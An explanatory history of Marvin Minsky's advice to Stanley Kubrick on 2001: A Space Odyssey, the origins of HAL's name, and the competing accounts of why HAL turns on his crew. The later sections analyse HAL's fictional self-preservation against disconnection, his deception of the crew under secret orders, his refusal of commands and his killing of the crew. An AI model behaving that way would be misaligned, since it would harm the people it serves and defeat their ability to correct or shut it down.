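# Marvin Minsky, "2001: A Space Odyssey" and HAL 9000

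## Who were Minsky, Kubrick and Clarke, and what does HAL do in the film?

*2001: A Space Odyssey* is a 1968 science fiction film. Stanley Kubrick directed it and wrote the screenplay with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, whose novel of the same name came out a few months after the premiere. Much of the story takes place on the Discovery, a spaceship bound for Jupiter and controlled by a talking computer, HAL 9000. HAL kills four of the five people on board before the survivor shuts him down. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a founder of research on artificial intelligence (AI), advised Kubrick on what computers might do by 2001.

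### The three men in 1964

In the spring of 1964 Kubrick was 35 and had just released *Dr. Strangelove*, a black comedy about nuclear war. In *What was HAL?*, Abrams (2017) traces Kubrick's taste for science fiction to the pulp magazines he read as a boy in the Bronx. A 1962 draft of *Dr. Strangelove* opened with an alien narrator looking back on a dead Earth.

Clarke, 46, was an English science fiction writer living in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka. Kubrick admired his books but thought he was a recluse. Roger Caras, who worked for Columbia Pictures and knew both men, cabled Clarke about the project. Clarke replied that he was "frightfully interested" and asked why Kubrick thought he was a recluse. Clarke's short story "The Sentinel" (1951), about an alien object on the Moon, was the starting point for the film.

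Minsky was 36, had a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton and taught electrical engineering at MIT. In 1951 he had built SNARC, which many people count as the first artificial neural network. Such a network is a computing system of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the connections. In 1956 he took part in the summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI as a field, and he then started a research group at MIT with the workshop's organiser, John McCarthy.

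MIT created its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory through a merger in July 2003, according to MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL 20/60 Timeline*, though accounts of the film sometimes call Minsky its director. In the 1960s Minsky had a research group at MIT. It began in 1958 according to Wiesner (1971), then MIT's provost, and in 1959 according to *A Marriage of Convenience* (Chiou, Music and colleagues, 2001), a student history of the group. Minsky later told the Academy of Achievement that "There wasn't any director" and that he or McCarthy, whichever of them was in that day, said yes or no. McCarthy left for Stanford in 1962, and the mathematician Seymour Papert soon took his place. In 1963 the group joined Project MAC, a large MIT computing programme that the Defense Department's research agency paid for.

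The group broke away in 1970. Wiesner's letter announcing the "formal establishment" of an Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, with Minsky and Papert as co-directors, is dated 25 January 1971, almost three years after the premiere. Greenblatt, Eastlake and Crocker (1967) had already used the name in *The Greenblatt Chess Program*, which places their work at the "Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of Project MAC". Someone writing in 1967 could fairly have said that Minsky helped to run an AI laboratory, though MIT had not yet formally set one up.

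### From the first contact to the premiere

Kubrick approached Clarke in March 1964, and the two met in New York that April. They worked out the story as a long prose treatment before turning it into a script. In February 1965 they submitted it to the studio MGM under the title *Journey Beyond the Stars*, and MGM agreed to provide a reported $5 million. Kubrick chose the present title two months later. Filming began in England in December 1965 and ended in July 1966, according to Abrams's chronology. The special effects then took most of another two years.

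Kubrick kept rewriting the script. In a 1966 *New Yorker* profile, excerpted on the blog Afflictor, Jeremy Bernstein reported Kubrick's estimate that the script would take the two writers about 2,400 hours. Bernstein also wrote that the talking computer, as then planned, would arrange the astronauts' meals, give them medical treatment and play chess with them. Kubrick had not yet chosen its voice, and joked that it might sound like the comedian Jackie Mason.

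After the shoot, Kubrick cut a voiceover narration, a ten-minute prologue of interviews with scientists and theologians, and a lot of explanatory dialogue. The film opened in Washington on 2 April 1968, and within days he cut another nineteen minutes. Clarke's novel came out in July.

### What computers could do in the mid-1960s

At the start of the decade, most computer users handed punched cards to an operator and came back later for the results. Chiou and colleagues explain that many groups had to share one machine because an IBM 709 cost $3 million in 1957. AI researchers suffered more than most because their programs needed constant correction. They needed "a dozen interactions an hour rather than one a day", as the MIT computer scientist Jerome Saltzer put it. MIT's remedy was time-sharing, in which one large computer switches rapidly among many users. They sat at typewriter-like terminals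 and typed any conversation they had with the computer.

According to Kubrick and Clarke, HAL is short for "Heuristically programmed ALgorithmic computer". An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for reaching a result, such as long division. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early in chess, that often leads to a good answer but does not guarantee one.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, surveyed AI research in 1963, and Muehlhauser (2016) quotes him at length in a study of early AI forecasts. Shannon wrote that some researchers were looking for a procedure that would solve every problem of a given class. Others programmed with heuristics, and he expected "remarkable advances" from them within ten or twenty years. A third group tried to imitate the brain's nerve cells. Shannon thought this work was important but slow, because the simulated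 networks had at most a few thousand cells, while he put the brain's total at about ten billion, and nobody knew how to connect so many.

Chess was a good test for heuristics. A program MIT students had finished by 1962 could beat amateurs, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and accomplished player, thought he could do better, and put fifty heuristics from his own knowledge of the game into his program, MacHack VI. It ranked all possible moves by plausibility, then looked ahead through replies and counter-replies, usually for only the top six or so.

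In *Mac Hack VI competes*, Krakauer (2010) recalls an early game from his time in the lab that exposed a weakness in the method. An opponent gave away two pieces and a pawn to lure the program's king into the middle of the board. The program's scoring put it far ahead, so it kept developing its other pieces, and the opponent checkmated it. The program had no rule about an exposed king, so Greenblatt began to write one.

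In 1967 MacHack VI became the first computer to play a person in a chess tournament. It earned a rating of 1400, the bottom of the range Krakauer describes as "an average tournament player". Greenblatt had started writing the program only in November 1966, after filming had ended. But HAL's easy win over an astronaut was one of the smaller advances the script imagined, since machines were beating amateurs before Kubrick met Clarke.

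HAL's conversation was far beyond that of ELIZA, the best-known conversational program of the time, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT. As Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA*, certain key words in a typed sentence triggered rules for taking the sentence apart, and the program built its reply from the pieces. The sample conversation in Weizenbaum's *Talking Cure* shows the method. When the user types that ELIZA is afraid of her, the program swaps the pronouns and asks whether it pleases her to believe so. When she mentions her father, it asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of him. The program had no representation of what fear or a father is.

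*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum intended ELIZA as a platform for research into how people and machines converse, not as a companion. Lane, Hay and colleagues found an original printout of the program in his archives and got it running again on an emulated IBM 7094, as they describe in *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025). Readers can now try it.

Minsky's group was working on machines that see and handle things. Bernstein's profile mentions a robot, then under construction, that could catch a ball. In the spring of 1968, as the film was opening, MIT demonstrated a computer connected to a television camera and a mechanical arm. According to Technology Review's *Real-World Machines* (1968), the system found toy blocks on a table by sight, judged their size and position, and stacked them into a tower or sorted them into piles without step-by-step instructions from an operator. It needed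 programmed knowledge of shapes, shadows and perspective, of how one object hides part of another, and of which stacks will stand up. Researchers had made progress on each of these separately. Combining them in one system was among the hardest parts of the project, and HAL combines far more.

Minsky was careful in that article, writing, "We do not like to predict how far artificial intelligence can be carried". He had been bolder a year before, when he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, made the most famous forecast of the period when he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date the forecast to 1965, when it appeared in one of Simon's books, but the sentence comes from a 1960 essay.

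The essay is milder than the quotation. Simon asked which jobs would go to machines, and answered that people would keep those in which their relative advantage was greatest, such as handling rough terrain or dealing with other people face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks this part of the essay holds up remarkably well. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant a machine with human intelligence in every area. Still, Simon did write that machines would have the technical ability, and his twenty years would have ended by 1985 at the latest, so a thinking computer in 2001 was a cautious guess by comparison.

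Other scientists were unconvinced. At a panel in 1961, Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs asked how long he would have to wait, and whether he would live that long. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's methods in a report titled "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". AI researchers mostly ignored it, but Muehlhauser read it half a century later and found it largely correct.

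### HAL aboard the Discovery

HAL enters the film when the Discovery is on its way to Jupiter. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three scientists lie in hibernation. HAL controls most of the ship's operations, including the scientists' life support. He watches through glowing red camera lenses around the ship and talks in the soft, unhurried voice of the actor Douglas Rain. He beats Poole at chess and takes an interest in Bowman's drawings. In a television interview with the crew, he says that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake and that they are all "foolproof and incapable of error".

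Later, HAL asks Bowman whether he has second thoughts about the mission and brings up the secrecy around its preparation. Then he interrupts himself to report that a unit that keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth will fail within 72 hours. Bowman goes out in a pod, a small one-man craft, and brings the unit in, but finds nothing wrong with it. HAL proposes that they put it back and wait for it to fail. Mission Control reports that its own 9000 computer, HAL's twin, shows that HAL is wrong. HAL blames the discrepancy on human error.

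Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to talk. They first give HAL an order, and when he does not respond they conclude that he cannot hear them. They agree to disconnect him if he turns out to be wrong. HAL watches them through the pod's window and reads their lips.

Poole goes outside to put the unit back. HAL takes control of Poole's pod and drives it at him, and Poole tumbles away into space with his air line cut. Bowman hurries after him in another pod without his helmet. While he is gone, HAL kills the three sleeping scientists by switching off their life support.

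When Bowman returns with Poole's body and orders HAL to open the pod bay doors, HAL refuses: "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." He tells Bowman that he knows of the plan to disconnect him and that the mission is too important for Bowman to put at risk. Bowman lets go of the body, opens the emergency airlock with the pod's mechanical arms, blows off the pod's door and crosses the vacuum without a helmet.

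Inside, he goes to the room that holds HAL's memory and pulls out the modules one at a time. HAL asks him to stop, saying that he is afraid and can feel his mind going. HAL's speech slows, and he returns to his earliest memories. He says that he became operational in Urbana, Illinois, on 12 January 1992, and that an instructor taught him a song. He sings it, "Daisy Bell", until his voice gives out.

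A recorded message then plays in which Heywood Floyd, the official behind the mission, explains that scientists have dug up an alien object on the Moon and that it sent a radio signal towards Jupiter. The Discovery is there to find out why. Floyd says that until now only HAL, of those on board, has known this. The film doesn't explain HAL's actions any further.

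## What did Minsky contribute to the film?

Jeremy Bernstein described Minsky's part in the film while Kubrick was still making it. In his *New Yorker* profile of November 1966, reprinted on the website Scraps from the Loft, Bernstein wrote that Kubrick had wanted to learn from Minsky whether the things he planned for his computers were likely by 2001, and "was pleased to find out that they were". Bernstein was in a good position to know, as a physicist and friend of Clarke's who played chess with Kubrick through much of the shoot. He had also known Minsky since their student days at Harvard, as he recalls in *This looks like a bird but no bird looks like this*. But he gave the consultation only three sentences, and nearly all the detail comes from Minsky himself, decades later.

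### What Minsky remembered

In January 2011 the television producer Christopher Sykes recorded Minsky, then 83, telling stories from his life. In Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, Minsky says that Kubrick "just turned up" one day to ask about computer graphics. Kubrick was touring the few places that had any, among them the Livermore laboratory in California and the University of Utah. He meant to make much of the film with computer graphics if they were good enough. He decided that animators were better, and artists drew the flickering displays on the film's computer screens by hand. Minsky thought this was the right decision.

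Kubrick was curious about artificial intelligence too, and invited Minsky to the studio outside London, where Minsky spent about three days. Kubrick wanted to play chess, as he had with Bernstein, but Minsky declined because he had a history of playing badly, so they talked instead. The main example Minsky gave of Kubrick's questions was whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky answered that their voices would be very good, but he doubted they would understand much of what they were saying.

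That answer is more cautious than the one Bernstein reported. Both could be accurate, since Kubrick presumably asked about more than speech, and a computer can play chess or order meals without understanding much. But Minsky was recalling the conversation 45 years later, when he knew how computer speech had turned out. In 1967 he was still forecasting artificial intelligence within a generation, so Bernstein's sentence is probably the better guide to what Kubrick took from the conversation.

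Minsky's most concrete claim is that he designed the pods' mechanical hands. After Kubrick told him a little about what was going to happen in the film, Minsky drew a pair of mechanical hands coming out of the craft, on the back of an envelope, he thought. "And they're exactly the ones he built," Minsky says in *I created part of "2001"*. The only evidence is his word, but the claim is easy to believe because his group at MIT was building mechanical arms at the time. If it is true, he designed something the plot needs, since Bowman uses the pod's arms to get back into the ship.

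He also remembered watching Kubrick change his mind about the alien object that scientists dig up on the Moon, which is a black slab in the film. In *Stanley Kubrick scraps the tetrahedron*, Minsky describes a small preview at which Kubrick showed a picture of a black tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, in a lunar crater. A visitor asked what the object was. Kubrick said it was a tetrahedron, and the visitor asked what shape that was. Minsky says Kubrick scrapped the tetrahedron because he wanted nothing in the film that people would not understand.

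Michael Benson, who published a long history of the production in 2018, gives another reason for the change of shape. In *11 Things You Didn't Know About '2001* (Benson, 2018), he says the object began as a translucent Plexiglas tetrahedron, and the film-makers changed it to a slab because Plexiglas cools better in that shape. Kubrick then disliked the clear slab, and the production designer, Tony Masters, suggested a black one. The visitor's question and the trouble with Plexiglas may both have contributed to the change. The tetrahedron is black in Minsky's account but translucent in Benson's, so at least one of them has that detail wrong, though in both accounts Minsky played no part in the decision.

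Minsky was nearly killed during the visit. The set for the Discovery's living quarters was a centrifuge, a 30-ton rotating drum 38 feet across. Lamps often exploded when they turned upside down inside it and showered the crew with hot glass, so everyone wore hard hats. Benson writes that Kubrick ordered the crew to turn the drum so that Minsky could see it working, and that a falling pipe wrench narrowly missed Minsky. The computer scientist David Stork heard the story from Minsky himself. In 1997 Stork published a book of essays on HAL and real computers, and his own essay in it mentions that Minsky nearly lost his life consulting on the film. *HAL Origins* reproduces that essay and parts of others from the book.

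### When the consultation took place

Minsky gave no dates for any of this, but other evidence narrows them down. Kubrick first wrote to Clarke in March 1964, and by the end of the summer of 1965 Bernstein found Kubrick at the MGM studio near London. Bernstein also wrote that Kubrick would travel by plane "under almost no circumstances". Kubrick therefore probably visited Minsky while still living in New York, when he could easily reach MIT by land. His dislike of flying makes the tour to California and Utah harder to believe. Minsky noticed this problem and guessed that Kubrick hadn't yet developed the fear.

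The studio visit came later. In *What was Stanley Kubrick like?*, Minsky recalls having a pocketful of Super Balls, a very bouncy rubber toy that had just come out. Kubrick liked them so much that he threw one over a house and ran round to catch it. The toy went on sale in 1965, and the centrifuge set was already turning when Minsky visited, which suggests that he came around the start of filming in December 1965 or in the months after it. The tetrahedron suggests the earlier end of that range, unless Minsky is combining two visits.

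Kubrick was looking for computer advice elsewhere in the same period. Cinephilia & Beyond's *We are badly in need of a mad computer expert* takes its title from a memo he sent on 22 September 1965 to Roger Caras, by then vice-president of his production company. Abrams, who worked from Kubrick's archive, writes that Kubrick wanted IBM to assign the expert, who would "be around and advise on dialogue and jargon". Three months before filming began, he still had nobody to tell him how computer people talk. Minsky had a laboratory to run, and three days of his time would not have been enough for the job.

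### How much influence did he have?

Minsky said that Kubrick "wouldn't tell me the plot", and that he therefore knew little about HAL except that the film would include an intelligent machine. Kubrick asked him what computers might plausibly do, and Minsky told him. Because Minsky did not know the story, he could not have advised on whether a computer would turn on its crew, or why.

There is good reason to believe him. Benson writes that Kubrick delayed publication of Clarke's novel, and so Clarke's payment, partly because he did not want anyone to know the plot before the film came out. The plot was also unsettled. Benson credits Douglas Trumbull, who worked on the visual effects, with the idea that HAL should kill most of the crew. Trumbull thought this would tie up some loose ends, but Kubrick at first rejected it angrily. Depending on when this happened, Kubrick may not yet have had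 a finished version of HAL's revolt to keep from Minsky.

Stork rated Minsky's part much higher. In a tribute written after Minsky died in 2016, he said that nobody except Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on the film's look and its vision of computing. He wrote that Kubrick had asked Minsky "innumerable questions" about what computers might do and, especially, what they might look like. Stork had talked with Minsky for hours about this and other subjects, much longer than the few minutes that Sykes recorded. His book, *HAL's Legacy*, includes an interview with Minsky titled "Scientist on the Set".

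Stork was also writing from memory about a man he admired. He says he had long conversations with Minsky "around 1999", when he was working on the book, but Publishers Weekly's *Dave, My Mind Is Going* (1996) announced in December 1996 that the book was due the next month. An error of a few years doesn't discredit the rest of the tribute, but it does make the tribute a weak basis for ranking everyone who worked on the film.

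Benson takes a view closer to Stork's. In Science Friday's *50 Years Ago* (2018), a radio interview, he calls the production a research and development project. He says that Kubrick and Clarke "always went to the top people" and took their advice seriously, citing Minsky as an example. Minsky's assurance may well have mattered to Kubrick, who was planning a computer far beyond any that existed and was told by one of the leading researchers in the field that it was reasonable.

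Minsky's influence on the look of the film's computers, beyond the pod's hands, is harder to see. He said the animators made the screens. Bernstein counted 35 artists and designers and more than 20 special-effects people on the production, besides its scientific advisers, and they worked on it for months or years.

### Did Minsky give HAL his name?

Clarke and Kubrick tried several names before HAL. In Clarke's early drafts the computer was a roughly humanoid robot called Socrates. By July 1965, when they finished the first full screenplay, it was Athena, after the Greek goddess of wisdom, and was to have a woman's voice. On 4 October 1965 Kubrick wrote to Caras that he acknowledged the criticism of "Athena" and planned to change the name. A draft of February 1966, which according to Abrams was mostly Kubrick's work, uses the name "Hal". The new name therefore dates from the autumn or winter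 in which Minsky probably visited the studio.

Benson credits Minsky with the words behind the name HAL, "heuristic" and "algorithmic". Abrams (2018), reviewing Benson's *Space Odyssey*, thought that the book had cleared up the question and that Minsky had possibly supplied the acronym as well. Benson was less sure on the radio that month, saying that Minsky had suggested the words but that he did not know whether Minsky or the film-makers had turned them into HAL.

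The timing fits with Minsky having named HAL, and "heuristic" was a word that AI researchers used every day and few other people used at all. But Minsky doesn't take credit for the name in the recording in which he takes credit for the hands, and he said that he knew little about HAL. Naming one of the most famous computers in fiction would be an odd thing to leave out. Gizmodo's *Stanley Kubrick worried the psychotic HAL 9000 would offend IBM* quotes a passage from Clarke's book *The Lost Worlds of 2001* in which Clarke explains what the letters stand for, without crediting anyone.

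Minsky may have offered the words "heuristically" and "algorithmic" to describe how such a machine would work, and someone else may have derived the name HAL from them. The acronym is slightly forced, since it takes one letter from the first word and two from the second. Benson's claim is plausible but not settled.

Clarke was writing to deny that HAL's name was a deliberate reference to IBM, which is what you get by moving each letter of HAL one place along the alphabet. According to Woot's *Was the Name of HAL in 2001 a Secret Salute to IBM?*, the science writer Martin Gardner spread this idea, and Clarke wrote to *Scientific American* the next month. He said that IBM had given the film a good deal of help, that he and Kubrick were embarrassed, and that they would have changed the name if they had noticed the coincidence. In his sequel *2010: Odyssey Two*, HAL's creator calls the theory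 "utter nonsense".

Abrams suspects that the denials were misdirection, and Benson thinks that the shift may have been "subliminal". Both were impressed by how unlikely a coincidence seems. Abrams cites the critic Leonard Wheat, who put the odds against it at 8,788 to 1. The figure appears to come from dividing the number of possible three-letter strings, 26 × 26 × 26 or 17,576, by two, because two strings, HAL and JCN, can be made by moving every letter of IBM one place in the alphabet in the same direction.

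But Kubrick and Clarke wanted a name that sounded like a person's and could stand for something technical, so they were choosing from a small number of short men's names rather than picking three letters at random. Fans would also have noticed other coincidences, with other companies or other codes. A coincidence was therefore much more likely than Wheat's odds imply, and Clarke's denial is easier to believe than a private joke at the expense of a company whose goodwill the production needed.

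### Was the astronaut Kaminski named after him?

In his review of Benson's book, Abrams writes that one of HAL's sleeping victims was named after Minsky as a reward for his help with the name. The victim must be Kaminski, whose name closely resembles Minsky's.

The timing doesn't fit the idea that Kaminski's name was a reward, because the character was named before HAL was. Kaminski appears in the earliest draft as one of two hibernating test subjects whose oxygen Socrates refuses to turn off. Kubrick and Clarke had replaced Socrates with Athena by July 1965, and they did not settle on HAL until that autumn at the earliest.

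The name could still be a nod to Minsky if Kubrick or Clarke already knew of him when they wrote that draft. Kubrick probably first visited MIT between the spring of 1964 and the summer of 1965, while he and Clarke were writing the early versions. Neither Minsky nor Bernstein gave the date of the visit, so it is unclear whether it came before the draft. Kaminski is also a common Polish surname, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

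### Who else shaped HAL?

People have also given the British mathematician I. J. Good credit for HAL. The Chessprogramming wiki lists him as an adviser alongside Minsky, and Clarke's novel mentions the two together. But the wiki gives no detail of what Good advised on, and Bernstein named only Minsky, so Good's part is much less certain than Minsky's.

IBM's part is the best documented. The company prepared an elaborate design for Athena, which Kubrick rejected. In August 1965 Frederick Ordway, a space expert on the production, told Caras to continue with IBM but plan for "something less complex". Kubrick wanted a computer room with input and output devices that the actors could use in action scenes. Ordway relayed his demand for "hardware, hardware, hardware" and also mentioned "major plot changes". IBM supplied equipment and helped with the newspad, a flat electronic screen on which the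 astronauts read the news.

One of the changes put IBM in an awkward position. On 31 August 1966, a month after shooting had ended, Kubrick asked Caras whether IBM knew that a main theme of the story was "a psychotic computer". He did not want to get anyone into trouble or leave the company feeling swindled. Caras replied on 13 September that he had told IBM about the change some time earlier, and had just telephoned its head of public relations to repeat that HAL causes human deaths. IBM had no objection as long as the film never linked its name to the equipment failure. According to a book that Abrams cites, IBM later insisted that its logos be removed from the Discovery's instrument panels, though the logo is still visible elsewhere in the film.

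The song HAL sings as Bowman shuts him down came from a real computer. In the early 1960s Clarke heard John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, demonstrate an IBM machine singing "Daisy Bell", with an accompaniment by his colleague Max Mathews. The chess came from Kubrick, who had once hustled games in a New York park. He first filmed HAL and Poole playing a different board game, pentominoes, but decided viewers would better appreciate the difficulty of chess. In his essay in *HAL Origins*, Murray Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, traces the moves to a real game between two little-known players in Hamburg.

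Accounts differ on which member of the production suggested the lip-reading. Abrams, reporting on Benson's book, credits Gary Lockwood, the actor who played Poole. Benson's own article credits an offhand remark by the associate producer, Victor Lyndon. One may have suggested that the astronauts talk privately in the pod, and the other that HAL read their lips. According to Stork, this was the only scene Clarke thought technologically implausible for 2001.

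HAL's fear came from Clarke and Kubrick. When Benson asked Clarke whether he had written the scene in which Bowman disconnects HAL, Clarke said that of course he had. Kubrick's widow, Christiane, later told Benson that Clarke came up with the idea of an artificial intelligence that could feel pain and fear, and that her husband wrote the words.

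## Why does HAL turn on his crew, and what did that do to public ideas of AI?

HAL explains himself only once in the film, when he tells Bowman, who is outside the pod bay doors, that he is protecting the mission and will not let the astronauts disconnect him. Clarke's novel gives a fuller explanation, in which HAL breaks down because he has orders to deceive the crew. Kubrick told an interviewer that HAL could not accept having made a mistake. These accounts can all be true because they mostly cover different stages of the breakdown.

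### Self-defence

HAL's own account fits the order of events, since he attacks nobody until he learns of the plan to disconnect him. His victims then include the three sleeping scientists, whom Bowman could have woken for help.

It is harder to tell whether HAL is protecting himself or the mission. A 1997 article in The Independent called his motives "not selfish", because he knew that the Discovery could not complete its mission without him. Bowman reaches Jupiter without him, so if HAL believed this, he was wrong. While Bowman is pulling out the memory modules, HAL says that he still has "the greatest enthusiasm and confidence in the mission" and that he is afraid, so he seems to care about both the mission and himself.

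HAL reported a fault in a working antenna unit before the astronauts had any reason to disconnect him, so self-defence doesn't explain the report. The report itself led them to consider disconnecting him.

### Conflicting instructions

Clarke's explanation starts earlier. In the novel he describes HAL's thoughts, in passages that Dennett and Stork (2020) quote in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*. HAL is aware only of a conflict "between truth, and concealment of truth", which is slowly destroying his integrity. Clarke returned to the idea in his 1982 sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, works out what went wrong. The reasoning goes like this:

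1. HAL's builders designed him to process information accurately and to hide nothing.
2. The officials behind the mission ordered him to hide its purpose from Bowman and Poole, the two people he talked to every day.
3. If he tells them the truth, he disobeys the order. If he deceives them, he goes against his design. He can't escape by avoiding them, because he runs their ship.
4. The conflict lasts as long as there is someone on board from whom he must keep the secret.
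5. If the crew are dead, he has nobody to deceive. He can report everything truthfully to Mission Control, which already knows the secret, and he has orders to continue the mission alone in an extreme emergency.

Killing the crew solves HAL's problem only if he values their lives less than his instructions. Socrates, the computer in the earliest draft, has the opposite priorities. He refuses to turn off his test subjects' oxygen, which is almost exactly what HAL does to the sleeping scientists. Socrates cites the First Law of Robotics, a rule from Isaac Asimov's stories that forbids a robot to harm a human being.

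The explanation fits HAL's attack on the scientists less well than his attacks on Bowman and Poole, since he had no need to lie to people who were asleep. In the novel, after Bowman starts to wake the scientists, HAL kills them by opening the airlocks and letting out the ship's air. In the film, they are still in hibernation when he kills them, and self-defence explains their deaths better.

Clarke did not think the secret alone would have made HAL a killer. According to the study guide LitCharts' summary of the chapter, the strain leads HAL into errors, but he might have endured it if he had not also been threatened with disconnection. HAL has never slept and does not know that a mind can wake up again, so he believes disconnection means death. He then decides, without anger or pity, to remove "the source of his frustrations".

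The film offers some support for this. Just before HAL reports the fault, he tells Bowman he can't shake the suspicion that there are "extremely odd things about this mission". Since HAL already knew the secret, he may have been testing how much Bowman knew, or coming as close as he could to telling him. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?* points out that early drafts of the script also mention the order to withhold information, which Kubrick left out of the finished film.

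In *2010* Chandra calls HAL's condition a "Hofstadter-Moebius loop". The term sounds like computer science, but Clarke made it up, and his explanation of HAL's behavior works just as well without it. Foundalis (2001), in *Clarke, 2010, and "Hofstadter-Moebius loop"*, reports asking Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist known for his writing on self-reference, what he thought of the phrase. Hofstadter was amused but saw no deep meaning in it, and he was a little bothered that people reduced his work to a label.

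The sequel also includes something like a test of this explanation. Chandra restarts HAL and later tells him honestly that the crew's escape will leave him behind to be destroyed. This is a worse threat than disconnection, but this time nobody has asked HAL to lie, and he cooperates and harms no one. The scene reflects Clarke's view fourteen years after the film, which Kubrick may not have shared.

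### A computer that could not be wrong

Kubrick gave a different explanation to the critic Joseph Gelmis, who interviewed him in 1968 and exchanged letters with him into 1969. In Gelmis's book *The Film Director as Superstar*, Kubrick says HAL had an emotional crisis because he "could not accept evidence of his own fallibility". Kubrick called the result a nervous breakdown and didn't mention the secret orders.

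The film supports this too, since HAL boasts of a perfect record and won't accept his twin's verdict on the antenna unit. He replies that such discrepancies have "always been due to human error", which Shmoop's *HAL (Douglas Rain)* treats as the start of an existential crisis.

HAL may have made an earlier mistake, during his chess game with Poole. In his essay in *HAL Origins*, Murray Campbell explains that HAL announces a move as "Queen to Bishop three" when he should say "Bishop six", describing it from the wrong side of the board. Poole doesn't notice. Campbell could not say whether Kubrick planted the error or missed it.

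The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought HAL's supposed perfection was the weakest point in the story. In the essay that he and Stork republished, Dennett says that a computer programmed with heuristics and also incapable of error "verges on self-contradiction". Heuristics don't guarantee a right answer, so HAL could be extremely reliable but not infallible. Kubrick's explanation still works, because a computer that wrongly believes it can't make mistakes has to conclude, whenever it makes one, that someone else is at fault.

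Kubrick's account explains why HAL won't back down, but not why he made the mistake about the antenna. The accounts work best together. The secret puts HAL under strain, he makes an error and can't admit it, the astronauts plan to disconnect him, and he kills them to prevent it. Clarke's novel has all of these steps and compares HAL to a neurotic who would have denied his own symptoms. Kubrick told Gelmis that the book explained things "much more explicitly" than the film and that he valued some ambiguity, so he probably did not want viewers to be sure.

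### Does HAL deserve the blame?

Kubrick was sure that HAL had a mind. In a February 1966 draft that Abrams quotes, he described HAL as "a conscious being, capable of pain and pleasure". In the film, he gave Bowman a more careful view. Bowman tells a television interviewer that HAL acts as if he has genuine emotions, but that he doesn't think anyone can truthfully say whether they are real.

Dennett asked whether a court could convict HAL of murder. The law generally requires a guilty mind, meaning that the killer acted with a certain purpose or belief, or was negligent. It doesn't require remorse or any other emotion. Dennett thought IBM's chess computer Deep Blue already had limited purposes and beliefs but could not think about its own thinking, which he considered necessary for moral responsibility. HAL has this ability, as he shows when he remarks that he has never seen anything quite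 like the antenna problem before, and when he complains that he finds certain suspicions hard to put out of his mind.

Dennett then considered what might excuse HAL. If the stress of the mission had damaged HAL's emotional balance, he would be less responsible, as a mentally ill person would be. If his training had left him unable to respond to reasons, he would resemble someone who had been brainwashed. The last excuse was duress, which applies to people who do harm because every alternative would be suicidal. Dennett argued that disconnecting HAL was assault and not murder, because Bowman removes the memory modules without destroying them. But HAL may not have known that anyone could revive him, and Dennett thought this might justify self-defence.

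The argument is strongest for the killing of Poole, who had agreed to the plan to disconnect HAL. The three sleeping scientists knew nothing of the plan and could not have carried it out. A person who killed three unconscious bystanders because they might later help an attacker would struggle to plead duress. Dennett did not reach a verdict. In Clarke's version, some of the blame also belongs to the officials who ordered HAL, a machine built to be honest, to lie.

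### What was new about HAL?

Machines had been turning on people in fiction for decades. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and kill every human but one. In Jean-Luc Godard's film *Alphaville* (1965), a computer with a croaking voice rules a city and outlaws emotion. The computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) hates humanity and tortures its last survivors.

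Isaac Asimov had already written about a machine with conflicting instructions in "Runaround" (1942). A robot on Mercury has an order to fetch a chemical from a dangerous place and a rule that it must protect itself. The two balance at a certain distance from the danger, so the robot runs in circles. The heroes break the deadlock by putting a man in danger, because the robot, unlike HAL, has a rule that it must save a human life before it does anything else.

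Unlike most of these machines, HAL begins as a capable colleague who shows no ill will towards the crew. Campbell points out that when HAL announces checkmate, Poole resigns almost at once without checking the moves. Audiences tend to like HAL at this stage, and many go on sympathising with him. Stork notes that the astronauts talk about ham sandwiches and show less feeling than HAL does.

Kubrick first recorded the actor Martin Balsam as HAL's voice but thought he sounded "a little bit too colloquially American". He replaced Balsam with Douglas Rain, whose accent Kubrick called bland. Rain keeps nearly the same pleasant tone when HAL plays chess and when he leaves Bowman outside to die, so viewers can't tell from his voice when HAL has become dangerous.

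### Fame and influence

Kubrick told Gelmis that he wanted people to think about what it would be like to share a planet with machines as intelligent as themselves. It is hard to say how many did. Kloman, who interviewed Kubrick in 1968 for *In 2001, Will Love Be a Seven-letter Word?*, reported lukewarm reviews and puzzled viewers. Some critics complained that HAL was more interesting than the astronauts.

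Among the reviews Abrams quotes, John Allen of *The Christian Science Monitor* compared HAL with Hitler, as a false version of the superman. Joseph Morgenstern of *Newsweek* thought HAL behaved like the injured party in a quarrel between gay lovers. Kubrick denied intending anything of the kind. Abrams chose these reviews for an essay on Jewishness and gender in the film, so they don't show how many critics the film left worried about real computers.

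HAL became a famous villain, but people can recognise and enjoy a villain without changing their minds about computers. The American Film Institute ranked him 13th on its list of the greatest film villains, and in 2003 he was among the first robots to enter the Robot Hall of Fame in Pittsburgh. Anthony Hopkins based his performance as Hannibal Lecter partly on him. The Los Angeles Times (1997) remembered him as "both scary and endearing".

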